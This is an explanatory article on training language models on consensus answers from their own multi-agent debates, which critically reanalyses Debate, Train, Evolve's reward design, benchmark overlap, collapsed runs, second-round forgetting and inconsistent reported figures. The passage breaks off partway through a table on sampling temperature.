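# Repeated training on a model's own debates: why accuracy can fall, and how held-out tasks show when to stop

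## How a model is trained on its own debates

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train on examples that people have written or checked, which are expensive and limited in supply. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained models on text that the models produce themselves. In one version, several copies of a model answer the same question, compare their answers and revise them. The developers then train the model on the answer that most of the copies end up with, without anyone checking it.

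The first round of such training usually raises accuracy, but not in every case. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained six models this way. After one round, Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, had gained 6.1 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems, and lost 2.4 points on GSM8K, the easier set from which GSM-Plus derives. Judging by the paper's detailed tables, the scores come from two copies of the model, each tested on the set it was trained on, so training on GSM8K apparently lowered accuracy on GSM8K itself. Possible reasons include what the training rewards and how much it changes the model.

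### Two older techniques

Models were trained on their own reasoning before they were trained on debates of this kind. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions with known answers. They trained it on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model until accuracy stopped rising. Where the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and kept any reasoning that then led to it. The method needs a correct answer for every training question, which debate training tries to avoid needing. Zelikman and colleagues also trained from the original model again in each round, to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples at the expense of general skill). Srivastava and colleagues instead continue from the model that the previous round produced, so any damage from one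 round carries over into the next.

In the form of debate used here, copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. It was first used to improve answers without any training. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues ran three copies of a ChatGPT model on GSM8K problems. One copy alone got 77% right, a majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work got 81%, and debate got 85%. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so debate's advantage over voting on this test could be due to chance. In one debate, about gems in a treasure chest, a copy changed its answer from 225 to 560 and then to the correct 595 as it read another copy's working. Du and colleagues also pointed out that debates could supply training data, an idea that later work took up.

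### One question through the cycle

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to work out how much money she makes a day.

Three copies of one model receive the question. The model picks its words partly at random, so the copies can write different solutions. Suppose the first and third subtract seven eggs, get nine and answer $18, while the second leaves out the muffins and answers $26. The program that runs the debate then pastes each solution into the other copies' prompts and asks for an updated answer. Srivastava and colleagues also instruct each copy to state what could be wrong with its own answer, to name a flaw in two other solutions, and to change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning. They designed these instructions after finding that copies given Du and colleagues' simpler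 prompt often dropped a correct answer for a confident wrong one.

In the duck example, the second copy accounts for the muffin eggs it had missed and changes its answer to $18. All three copies now agree, so the debate ends. If they still disagreed after a set number of exchanges (five in the published algorithm), a majority vote would decide the answer.

The $18 is now the *consensus label*, the answer that the copies agree on or vote for and that training treats as correct. The recorded reasoning and answers form a *debate trace*. Srivastava and colleagues condense each trace, keeping mainly the steps that at least two copies shared, and then train the model with a score. A solution earns 2 points for matching the consensus label, half a point for the right format, and up to half a point for being short. The score does not use the true answer, so if two copies had forgotten the muffins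 and outvoted the third, training would have given $26 the same 2 points. The trained model then replaces the previous one in the debate, and the cycle repeats with a new batch of questions.

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) train several models instead of one, each on its own successful solutions, so that the models become different from one another. Some specialise in first answers and others in criticising and revising. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) train a single model but also use the solutions that lost the vote as examples of what to avoid. They call their method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA).

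### Debate turns and training rounds

The procedure has two nested loops, and papers tend to call both "rounds". Here a *debate turn* is one exchange of answers within a single debate, and a *training round* is one full cycle of generating debates, training on them and replacing the old model. Subramaniam and colleagues, for instance, ran two debate turns per question and up to five training rounds.

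The distinction between the debate loop and the training loop matters because accuracy can fall in either. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among ten different groupings of three models without training any of them. On questions of everyday knowledge, all ten groups did worse after debating than when they voted on their first answers, by 0.8 to 8 points, though the smallest drops are within the noise. Copies that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

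In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the accuracy of teams of ten identical models at each turn on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy fell from 27.7% to 18.3%, then rose to 20.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's improved at every turn. Part of Ministral's fall may be an artefact of the experiment's limit of 350 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, which had cut off many of that model's answers on another test.

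A loss of accuracy during a debate lasts only as long as that debate, because the model's weights don't change. A loss over training rounds is stored in the weights, so it appears even when one copy of the model answers alone. Each kind of loss can worsen the other, since a debate that reaches a wrong answer produces a wrong label for training.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Once the debates are over there are three common ways to train on them.

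Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate solutions that ended in the consensus label. It changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write those same texts, and it does not use solutions that lost the vote.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, here a solution that reached $18 and one that reached $26. It raises the probability of the first relative to the second, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. Because the comparison covers the whole text, training can reward or penalise individual steps of reasoning as well as final answers. Samanta and colleagues draw their pairs from the last turn of each debate, so a unanimous debate gives them no pair.

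In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model (the "policy") writes a group of fresh solutions to each question during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each solution gets a reward, and training weights the solution by that reward minus the group's average. If three of four solutions reach $18 and get a reward of 1, and the fourth gets 0, the average is 0.75. Training then makes the three more likely, with a weight of 0.25 each, and the fourth less likely, with a weight of 0.75. Many versions also divide by the spread of rewards in the group. When all four solutions match the label, or none does, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. If the reward also favours brevity, solutions in a unanimous group would still get different rewards because their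 lengths differ, and training would push the model towards the shorter ones.

### Measuring drift and setting randomness

Every training round moves the model's probabilities, and researchers usually express how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question with a few possible answers *a*,

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(*a*) × ln( p_new(*a*) / p_old(*a*) ).

Suppose the old model answers $18 with probability 0.6 and $26 with probability 0.4, and training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and about 0.46 if training had raised the probability of $18 to 0.99. The divergence measures only how much the probabilities changed, so this shift would give 0.23 whether $18 was right or wrong.

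The divergence also depends on which model counts as the "old" one. During training, Srivastava and colleagues apply a small penalty proportional to the model's divergence from the original, untrained model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a penalty as a standard part of GRPO. But when Srivastava and colleagues report how much a second round changed a model, they measure its divergence from the model produced by the first round, so the two kinds of figures are not comparable.

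The other setting is the *sampling temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. For example, if two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these become roughly 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier word. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. A debate among identical copies needs some randomness, and Bertalanič and Fortuna chose 0.4 because copies running at 0 would disagree too little. GRPO also uses a temperature when the model writes its practice solutions. Srivastava and colleagues list temperatures of 1.0 and 0.0 for their debates, and 0.8 and 0.2 for the training runs.

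### The question sets and how researchers divide them

Most of the evidence comes from a few public collections of questions with known answers, or benchmarks:

- GSM8K has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems like the one about the ducks, each taking two to eight steps of calculation.
- GSM-Plus contains 10,552 problems, eight variations on every GSM8K test problem.
- MATH consists of competition problems at five levels of difficulty, of which Subramaniam and colleagues use the lowest three.
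- ARC is a collection of multiple-choice science questions in two parts, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge; the second part holds questions that simple text-matching programs tend to get wrong.
- CommonsenseQA asks 12,247 five-option questions about everyday knowledge, some of them ambiguous, and people score about 89%.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can still solve math problems after small changes to them. Its variations of the duck problem include one that changes the 16 eggs to 20, one in which Janet uses two more eggs for a hair mask, and one that gives her earnings and asks for the price of an egg. Another leaves out the number of eggs, and the right response is to point out that it is missing. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, scored 93% on the original problems and 86% on the variations, while people did about equally well on both. *GSM-SEM* (2026) lists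 GSM8K's familiarity and uniform format among the concerns about it. Small models still have room to improve on GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the smallest that Srivastava and colleagues trained, started at 63%.

Researchers divide such questions by use. *Training data* are the questions whose debates change the model's weights. A *validation set* is kept out of training, but researchers use it to make choices, such as what temperature to set or when to stop. A *test set* is also kept out of training, and they use it once, after making every choice, to report the result. If they pick the best of several models by test score, the test set becomes a validation set, and the winning score will be too high on average because it partly reflects luck. A *held-out task* is a whole set of questions kept out of training and used only for measuring. Measuring accuracy on it requires the true answers, which the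 rest of the process does not use.

Subramaniam and colleagues train on 500 problems from each collection and evaluate on another 500; Samanta and colleagues train on 1,500 and evaluate on 500. *Debate, Train, Evolve* separates training and test questions less clearly. For GSM-Plus, Srivastava and colleagues generate debates from a pool of 10,552 questions and list 2,400 for testing. The GSM-Plus code page offers a set of 2,400 sampled from the same 10,552. If they tested on that set, their models debated and trained on the test questions. The models never saw the true answers, so the leak is milder than usual, but a gain on GSM-Plus could still come partly from practice on the test questions. GSM8K has separate training and test problems, so the overlap casts more doubt on Qwen-2.5-7B's 6.1-point gain on GSM-Plus than on its 2.4-point loss on GSM8K.

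## What one and two rounds did in Debate, Train, Evolve

Srivastava and colleagues trained six openly available models on their own debates: four Qwen-2.5 models with about 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. In their main results, one training round raised accuracy in most cases, by up to 13.9 points. A second round, run on five of the models, added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The first round looks less dependable in the appendix's detailed tables, where many individual runs ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model and three ended with accuracy close to zero.

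### The loop in detail

Each training round follows the cycle from the duck example: the copies debate, a program condenses the debates, GRPO trains the model, and the trained model replaces the old one. The program keeps steps that several copies wrote and any step that introduces a new symbolic manipulation, such as a rearranged equation. During GRPO, the model writes eight new solutions to each question. Besides the KL penalty, GRPO has a limit that removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in a single update. Rounds continue until accuracy on validation questions stops improving.

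Copies sometimes adopted another copy's wrong answer without adding any reasoning. On GSM-Plus, the debate instructions, called Reflect-Critique-Refine, cut the rate of this from 0.28 to 0.13. Averaged over eight models, debates with these instructions were more accurate than debates with Du and colleagues' prompt, by 3.7 points on GSM-Plus, 1.9 on GSM8K and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge. The prompts in the appendix of Debate, Train, Evolve are looser than the paper's description of the method. They ask each copy to look for errors in every solution and then defend, correct or adopt an answer, but they don't require a copy that changes its answer to add a new step of reasoning.

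The reward for a solution is

reward = 2 × [answer matches the consensus label] + 0.5 × [format is right] + 0.5 × exp(−length / 120),

where each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and length is in tokens. A solution of 120 tokens earns 0.18 points for brevity and one of 240 tokens earns 0.07, which looks negligible beside the 2 points for the answer. But this version of GRPO divides each solution's weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences when the rewards are close together.

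Suppose all eight solutions match the label in the right format, but four take 120 tokens and four take 240. The rewards are 2.68 and 2.57, the standard deviation is 0.06, and the weights are +1 and −1. The weights would be the same if the solutions were equally long and only four matched the label. So when the model already answers a question consistently, the formula pushes it towards shorter solutions as strongly as it pushes it towards the consensus label when the solutions are evenly split.

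It is uncertain whether this happened in the experiments, because the appendix describes a different reward. That reward gives 2 points for the answer and half a point each for format, for giving a number and for using the right tags, but nothing for brevity. Under it, the model would learn nothing from a group of matching, well-formatted solutions. In the notes to their code, Srivastava and colleagues mention five reward functions worth up to 4 points in total.

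The condensed reasoning also has no visible role in training. In the published algorithm, the model receives only the question, the reward compares its answer with the consensus label, and the GRPO formula doesn't use the reasoning. If the code follows the algorithm, the debates affect the weights only through their final answers, so a plain majority vote that reached the same answers would train the model in the same way.

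### The first round

The table gives each model's accuracy after one round, in percent, with the change from the untrained model in brackets. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, which the earlier version of the paper did not include.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 73.1 (+10.3) | 55.9 (+13.9) | 52.2 (+7.1) | 68.4 (−0.9) | 20.1 (+0.7) |
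| Qwen-3B | 86.1 (+2.0) | 69.5 (+7.8) | 67.1 (+5.7) | 84.0 (+0.4) | 30.5 (+2.4) |
| Qwen-7B | 88.3 (−2.4) | 74.7 (+6.1) | 77.2 (+4.1) | 90.9 (+3.7) | 35.2 (+2.4) |
| Qwen-14B | 93.7 (+0.9) | 78.9 (+7.1) | 80.1 (+3.9) | 93.1 (+2.9) | 43.6 (+2.3) |
| Llama-3B | 75.1 (+2.5) | 53.8 (+8.1) | 43.8 (+4.0) | 77.2 (+4.1) | 30.8 (+4.7) |
| Llama-8B | 86.8 (+5.1) | 66.2 (+10.6) | 49.4 (+2.7) | 86.5 (+8.9) | 34.1 (+6.6) |

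Only two of the thirty changes are losses. (The paper prints Qwen-3B's change on ARC-Challenge as a loss of 0.42, but the scores beside it, 83.53 and 83.95, show a gain.) On GSM-Plus, where the average gain is 8.9 points, a single trained model also beat a debate among three untrained copies by an average of 2.4 points. This is useful because one answer takes far less computation than a debate.

Most of these scores come from each model's best training run. For GSM8K, GSM-Plus and ARC-Challenge, Srivastava and colleagues trained every model in six ways, combining three lengths of training (2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps) with two sampling temperatures (0.8 and 0.2). For fifteen of the eighteen scores, the main table gives the highest of the six test results. Two of the other three, both on GSM-Plus, match none of the six runs. The table lists 69.50 for Qwen-3B, whose best run scored 69.13,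 and 78.88 for Qwen-14B, whose best run scored 75.88. If 78.88 is a misprint for 75.88, Qwen-14B gained 4.1 points, not 7.1.

Of the 36 runs, 32 beat the untrained model on GSM-Plus, 26 did on ARC-Challenge, and only 17 did on GSM8K. A developer who picked one of the six settings at random would have been slightly more likely to lower a model's GSM8K accuracy than to raise it.

The GSM-Plus gains look solid by this count, but they are hard to interpret because the task's training and test questions likely overlap. In one of the paper's comparisons, training on all 10,552 questions gave GSM-Plus scores 9.2 points higher, on average over three models, than training on a random 2,000. Debate, Train, Evolve attributes this to the wider coverage. But if the 2,400 test questions come from the same pool, the full set contains all of them, while a random 2,000 contains about 455. More data and more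 practice on the test questions would both raise the score.

The evidence for MATH and GPQA is more limited because Debate, Train, Evolve has no run-by-run results for them. GPQA has no training questions, and the paper doesn't name the dataset used to train the models before testing them on GPQA. Some of the trained models' GPQA scores also don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. For example, 30.5% of 448 questions is 136.6. These scores may be averages over several runs.

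The way of training mattered too. With the same computing budget, Srivastava and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT on the debates' answers and with DPO using the majority's answer as the preferred one. These are the resulting scores on GSM-Plus:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-3B | 61.8 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 74.7 |

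SFT lowered the accuracy of two of the three models in a single round, so a first round can fail even on the task where GRPO did best. The GRPO column repeats the figures from the main table, which come from the better of two temperatures. The paper doesn't describe a similar search for SFT or DPO, so part of GRPO's lead may be due to tuning.

### Why Qwen-7B got worse at GSM8K

Srivastava and colleagues call Qwen-7B's loss on GSM8K the only exception to the first round's gains on the two school-maths sets. Based on manual inspection, they attribute the loss to the model's first-round traces, which they say "over-emphasise shortcut heuristics that hurt easier questions". They give no examples of the shortcuts, no count of the traces containing them and no comparison with models that improved.

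Qwen-7B's loss of accuracy is probably real, because all six runs lowered its score, from 90.7% to between 84.0% and 88.3%. The main table shows the smallest of these losses, 2.4 points. At the higher temperature, the loss grew with training, from 2.4 points after 2,000 steps to 6.7 after 10,000. Five of Qwen-14B's six runs also ended below its starting score of 92.8%, by 1.0 to 6.2 points, and the main table shows the one that ended above it. These were the only two models that started above 90% on GSM8K.

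Some of the transfer results fit the shortcut explanation. After training on GSM8K, Qwen-7B scored 1.0 point higher on the harder GSM-Plus, so it did not become worse at maths in general, though the gain is about the size of the sampling error. After training on GSM-Plus, it reached 91.8% on GSM8K, 1.1 points above its untrained score. So training on debates did not always lower its accuracy on easy questions, although GSM-Plus consists of rewritten GSM8K test problems and may have served as practice for the GSM8K test.

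The brevity reward could be a more specific cause. A model that gets over 90% of the questions right will often write eight matching solutions, and under the main text's formula, only their lengths would then determine what it learns. Shorter solutions that skip a step could look like shortcuts to someone reading the traces. This would also explain why the two strongest models had the most consistent losses. The explanation is a guess, because Debate, Train, Evolve tested no version without the brevity term, and its appendix doesn't include the term.

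### Runs that collapsed

Three of the 36 first-round runs on GSM8K ended below 4% accuracy. Llama-3B started at 72.6%, and at temperature 0.8 it fell to 69.2% after 2,000 steps, 21.5% after 5,000 and 2.73% after 10,000. At temperature 0.2 it first rose to 75.1% after 5,000 steps, its best result, and then dropped to 3.26%. Llama-8B, also at 0.2, scored 84.9% after 5,000 steps and 0.15% after 10,000, which is two correct answers out of 1,319. Qwen-1.5B had a milder collapse on GSM-Plus at temperature 0.8, from 54.5% after 5,000 steps to 19.0% after 10,000.

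Srivastava and colleagues discuss the run that ended at 2.73%, but they overlook the 3.26% when they describe Llama-3B as more stable at the lower temperature. They also treat forgetting as mainly a problem of small models, although Llama-8B belongs to their larger group. They write that accuracy on GSM-Plus rises quickly until about 8,000 steps and then levels off, which can only be true of the settings that worked.

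A score near zero doesn't prove that a model can no longer do arithmetic. Grading requires an exact match with the final answer, which the model must place between particular tags. A model that stopped writing the tags, or started producing endless text, would score zero even if it could still calculate. Debate, Train, Evolve doesn't show any output from the collapsed models, so the cause is unknown. Training for 10,000 steps doesn't always cause a collapse, since both Llama models ended well above their starting scores after the same number of steps on GSM-Plus. The tables give only one score per setting, so it is unclear whether the same settings would fail again.

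### Transfer to tasks outside training

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on tasks they had not trained on. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy after training on GSM8K, followed by the change after training on GSM-Plus. In the first column, the test set is whichever of those two was not used for training.

| Model | Other maths set | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
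|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | +9.2 / +10.3 | −1.6 / −1.5 | +0.7 / +0.2 | −2.2 / −2.3 |
| Qwen-3B | +3.8 / +1.4 | +1.3 / +1.1 | +0.8 / +0.6 | +3.3 / +3.3 |
| Qwen-7B | +1.0 / +1.1 | +1.7 / +1.7 | +4.5 / +3.7 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Qwen-14B | +1.7 / +0.5 | +2.5 / +2.3 | +3.4 / +4.0 | +1.3 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3B | +6.7 / +3.8 | +2.5 / +1.9 | −1.1 / −3.9 | +3.1 / +3.5 |
| Llama-8B | +8.1 / +5.2 | +3.9 / +4.9 | +6.7 / +7.8 | +1.1 / +0.9 |

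After one round of training on GSM8K, all six models improved on GSM-Plus, by 5.1 points on average. This is the best evidence that the first round improved the models' maths, because the models had not practised on the test. Li and colleagues made GSM-Plus by rewriting GSM8K's test problems, which are separate from its training problems.

Qwen-1.5B made the largest gains in maths but lost about 2 points on CommonsenseQA and about 1.5 on ARC-Easy. The CommonsenseQA loss is not much larger than the test's standard error of about 1.4 points, but two separately trained copies lost almost the same amount. Llama-3B lost up to 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge. The models with at least 7 billion weights improved almost everywhere. Debate, Train, Evolve states that losses were confined to Qwen-1.5B and, to a lesser degree, Qwen-3B, but its table shows no loss for Qwen-3B, so the name may be a mistake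 for Llama-3B.

Debate, Train, Evolve concludes that debate training teaches general habits of reasoning, such as breaking numbers down and keeping track of units. But all four Qwen models scored higher on the science questions in ARC-Challenge after training on maths than after training on ARC-Challenge itself. Qwen-14B, for instance, reached 94.3% after training on GSM-Plus and 93.1% after training on ARC-Challenge. If the gain came from learning to reason about the subject, training on the subject should have helped more. Part of the gain could come from learning to put answers in the format that the grader expects, which any of the training sets would teach. Training a model on the format reward alone would have tested this, but the paper does not include that experiment.

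The average transfer gain is also smaller than the 5.8% "on all other benchmarks" that Srivastava and colleagues report in the abstract. The 48 changes in the table average 2.5 points, and those on the three non-maths tasks average 1.9. In the body of the paper, 5.8 is the average gain on GSM-Plus after training on GSM8K, but the table gives 5.1 for that gain.

### The second round

The appendix has second-round scores for four models. In that round, Srivastava and colleagues trained the models for 2,000 or 5,000 steps at each of the two temperatures, for four runs per task, and left out the 10,000-step runs. Whether the second round helped depends on which first-round scores we compare it with, so the table shows both the best of all six first-round runs and the best of the four that used the same lengths and temperatures as the second round.

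| Task and model | Untrained | Round 1, best of six | Round 1, best of same four | Round 2, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | 62.77 | 73.09 | 73.09 | 72.18 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3B | 84.08 | 86.13 | 86.05 | 86.05 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 90.67 | 88.32 | 88.32 | 88.17 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3B | 72.55 | 75.06 | 75.06 | 73.62 |
| GSM-Plus, Qwen-1.5B | 42.00 | 55.92 | 54.46 | 50.12 |
| GSM-Plus, Qwen-3B | 61.75 | 69.13 | 67.25 | 67.96 |
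| GSM-Plus, Qwen-7B | 68.62 | 74.71 | 73.38 | 73.75 |
| GSM-Plus, Llama-3B | 45.67 | 53.79 | 53.29 | 52.42 |

The best second-round score was lower than the best of the six first-round scores in all eight cases. This comparison favours the first round, which had two more attempts, and every model's best first-round score on GSM-Plus came from a 10,000-step run. Among only the four settings used in both rounds, the best second-round score was lower in five cases, equal in one and higher in two.

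Qwen-7B on GSM-Plus is one of the cases where whether accuracy rises or falls in the second round depends on which scores are compared. Its best score fell from 74.71 after one round to 73.75 after two. With 5,000 steps at temperature 0.8 in both rounds, its score rose from 73.38 to 73.75. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so neither difference is strong evidence by itself.

The second round was more accurate than the first in 15 of the 32 pairs of runs with the same settings. Qwen-7B improved in seven of its eight pairs, Qwen-3B improved in half, and Qwen-1.5B got worse in seven of eight. Llama-3B's results varied widely. It lost 30 points on GSM-Plus in one pair and gained 14 on GSM8K in another, where the first-round run had already collapsed. The results for Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B, at least, support the view in Debate, Train, Evolve that repeated training hurts smaller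 models more.

Two details weaken any such comparison. Debate, Train, Evolve doesn't identify which first-round model the second round started from. If it was the best one, a second-round score below 74.71 means Qwen-7B lost accuracy on GSM-Plus during the round, whatever the matched pairs show. The table captions also give different context lengths (the amount of text a model can handle at once): 256 tokens for the first round on GSM8K and 128 for the whole second round. If those figures are right, the second-round models had less room to write out their solutions.

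*Debate, Train, Evolve* measures forgetting after the second round as a model's best accuracy at any earlier stage, including before training, minus its accuracy after that round. It reports average forgetting of 0.92 points for models with at least 7 billion weights and 1.6 points for smaller ones. For the smaller models, the best scores in the appendix give about 1.8 points. The larger models' figure can't be checked because the appendix has no second-round scores for Llama-8B. On GSM8K, Qwen-7B's forgetting is 2.5 points, from 90.67 before training to 88.17 after the second round, and nearly all of that drop happened in the first round.

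The decline is larger when the trained models debate each other again. On GSM-Plus, three untrained copies of Qwen-7B scored 74.2% by debating. Debate accuracy rose to between 76.4% and 77.8% after one training round, depending on the debate settings, then fell to between 69.7% and 70.5% after two. Qwen-3B's debate accuracy also rose, from 68.0% to about 70%, then fell to about 64%. On GSM8K, debate accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points for either model between the first and second rounds. Srivastava and colleagues describe the two models' performance as relatively stable, which is true of GSM8K but not of GSM-Plus.

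The debates supply the training labels, so after this decline, a third round on questions like those in GSM-Plus would have begun with more wrong labels than the second. Oddly, Qwen-7B's debates scored below the 73.75% that the model reached alone after two rounds. Debate, Train, Evolve doesn't specify which of the second-round models took part, so a poor choice of model may account for some of the fall.

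### Where the paper's figures conflict

Srivastava and colleagues' "Debate, Train, Evolve" contains three statements about repeated training that disagree with its own tables. All three appear in both the earlier version and the one published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

After the second round, Qwen-7B scored 73.75 on GSM-Plus, 5.13 points above the untrained model's 68.62 but 0.96 points below its best first-round run. In its appendix, Debate, Train, Evolve instead describes the 5.13-point gain as a 5.13% improvement over first-round performance.

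In the second round, Qwen-1.5B's score on GSM-Plus fell from 55.92 to 50.12, a loss of 5.8 points. Debate, Train, Evolve gives these scores in its tables but reports the loss as 2.8 points in its main text. The error makes the worst second-round loss, measured between each model's best scores, look about half its real size. The model still finished 8 points above its starting score.

The last conflict is over Qwen-1.5B's first-round gain on GSM-Plus. Debate, Train, Evolve gives it as 33.5 points in a passage on sampling temperature, but as 13.92 in the main table. The model started at 42.0%, so a gain of 33.5 points would have taken it to 75.5%, above the best trained version of Qwen-7B. In the same sentence, the paper reports a second-round gain of 13.5 points and calls this a clear case of catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a model losing old abilities as it learns new ones. The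 paper doesn't give the starting score for either gain, and no pair of scores in its tables produces them.

The paper also gives two different values for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The value is 0.00002 where the paper describes the method, but 0.000005 where it reports the experiments and in the captions of the results tables. Anyone trying to reproduce the collapses or the second-round losses would need to know which is right, since a rate four times higher could by itself make training less stable.

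## Forgetting and drift away from the starting model

Srivastava and colleagues attribute their second-round losses to forgetting. They argue that repeated training moves a small model too far from its earlier version, so it loses abilities. They found that lower sampling temperatures reduced both the drift and the losses. But temperature also affects how accurate the debates are, so their experiment can't show whether drift or bad labels caused the losses. Better-controlled experiments on other kinds of training do link drift to forgetting, though their results differ on how close the link is.

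### Measuring forgetting

The usual formula comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, who trained image classifiers on one task after another. For each task, after training round *k*,

forgetting = best accuracy after any earlier round − accuracy after round *k*.

Srivastava and colleagues count the untrained model as round 0. Here are invented scores, in percent, for a model that trains on maths and never on science:

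| Task | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60 | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Science | 80 | 82 | 79 | 76 |

After round 3, forgetting is 72 − 71 = 1 point in maths and 82 − 76 = 6 points in science. The maths score is still 11 points above its starting score, while the science score is 4 points below. After round 2, forgetting in maths is 70 − 72 = −2 points, and a negative value means a new best score.

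Measuring forgetting from the best earlier score captures losses that follow a gain. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, a model's accuracy on its first task goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, then 50%. An older measure gives a loss of 20 points from the initial 70%, while theirs gives a loss of 30 points from the 80% peak. But the best of several scores is partly luck, so random variation alone tends to make measured forgetting positive.

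Chaudhry and colleagues designed the measure for tasks that a model has finished learning. Srivastava and colleagues apply it to tasks they are still training on, because their second-round scores cover only GSM8K and GSM-Plus. So *Debate, Train, Evolve* does not show how a second round affected performance on science or everyday-knowledge tasks.

A model whose maths scores went 70, 72, 72 would have reached a plateau with no forgetting. Overfitting is harder to distinguish from forgetting. It occurs within one task, when accuracy rises on the practised questions but falls on new questions of the same kind, and the formula counts that fall as forgetting. Telling the two apart requires scores on practised questions, new questions and other tasks.

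A change of answer format can also look like forgetting, as may have happened in the first-round runs that collapsed. Regrading the same outputs by hand would reveal this. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) similarly criticizes the formula because a difference in accuracy can't distinguish genuine forgetting from "simple confusion". Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, cite earlier studies suggesting that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can restore some lost abilities.

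### How training on one task changes another

A model uses the same weights for every subject. Srivastava and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a set of smaller matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA, but the additions take part in every answer too. For a small training step on maths,

change in science error ≈ −(step size) × (maths direction · science direction),

where each direction is the change of weights that would reduce that task's error fastest. The dot product is positive when the two directions are similar, and then practising maths also improves science. When they conflict, it is negative and science gets worse. The reward scores only maths solutions, so training gets no signal either way.

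The KL penalty is the only part of the training formula that refers to the original model. Srivastava and colleagues compute it on the training questions, so it restrains the model's answers about everyday knowledge only indirectly, through the shared weights. The penalty is also small, because they multiply the divergence by 0.02. A divergence of 0.37 would subtract about 0.007 points, while matching the consensus label adds 2 points.

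Training can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles both images and text, on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. Its score on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%, but its score on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in real-world scenes, fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

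The balance between gains and losses also depends on headroom, the share of questions a model still gets wrong. Suppose training corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 42% accuracy gains 17.4 points, loses 2.1, and ends at about 57%. One that starts at 91% gains 2.7 points, loses 4.6, and ends at about 89%. At these rates, any model that starts above about 86% would get worse.

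This resembles what happened to Qwen-1.5B on GSM-Plus and Qwen-7B on GSM8K, but headroom can't be the whole explanation. On ARC-Challenge, all six first-round runs of Qwen-14B improved on its starting score of 90.3%, while all six runs of Qwen-1.5B fell below its starting score of 69.2%. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, also found a pattern within GSM8K that headroom would not predict. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on accumulated synthetic data, got better at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at some weak ones, such as algebra.

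### The temperature experiment

Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5B for two rounds at each of four sampling temperatures. For three of them, they report the KL divergence between the first-round and second-round models:

| Temperature | KL divergence | Second round on GSM8K | Second round on GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | lost 2.0 points | gained far less than in round 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | recovered almost fully | within 0.9 points of round 1 |
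| 0.0 | 0.11 | gained 3.3 points | levelled off |

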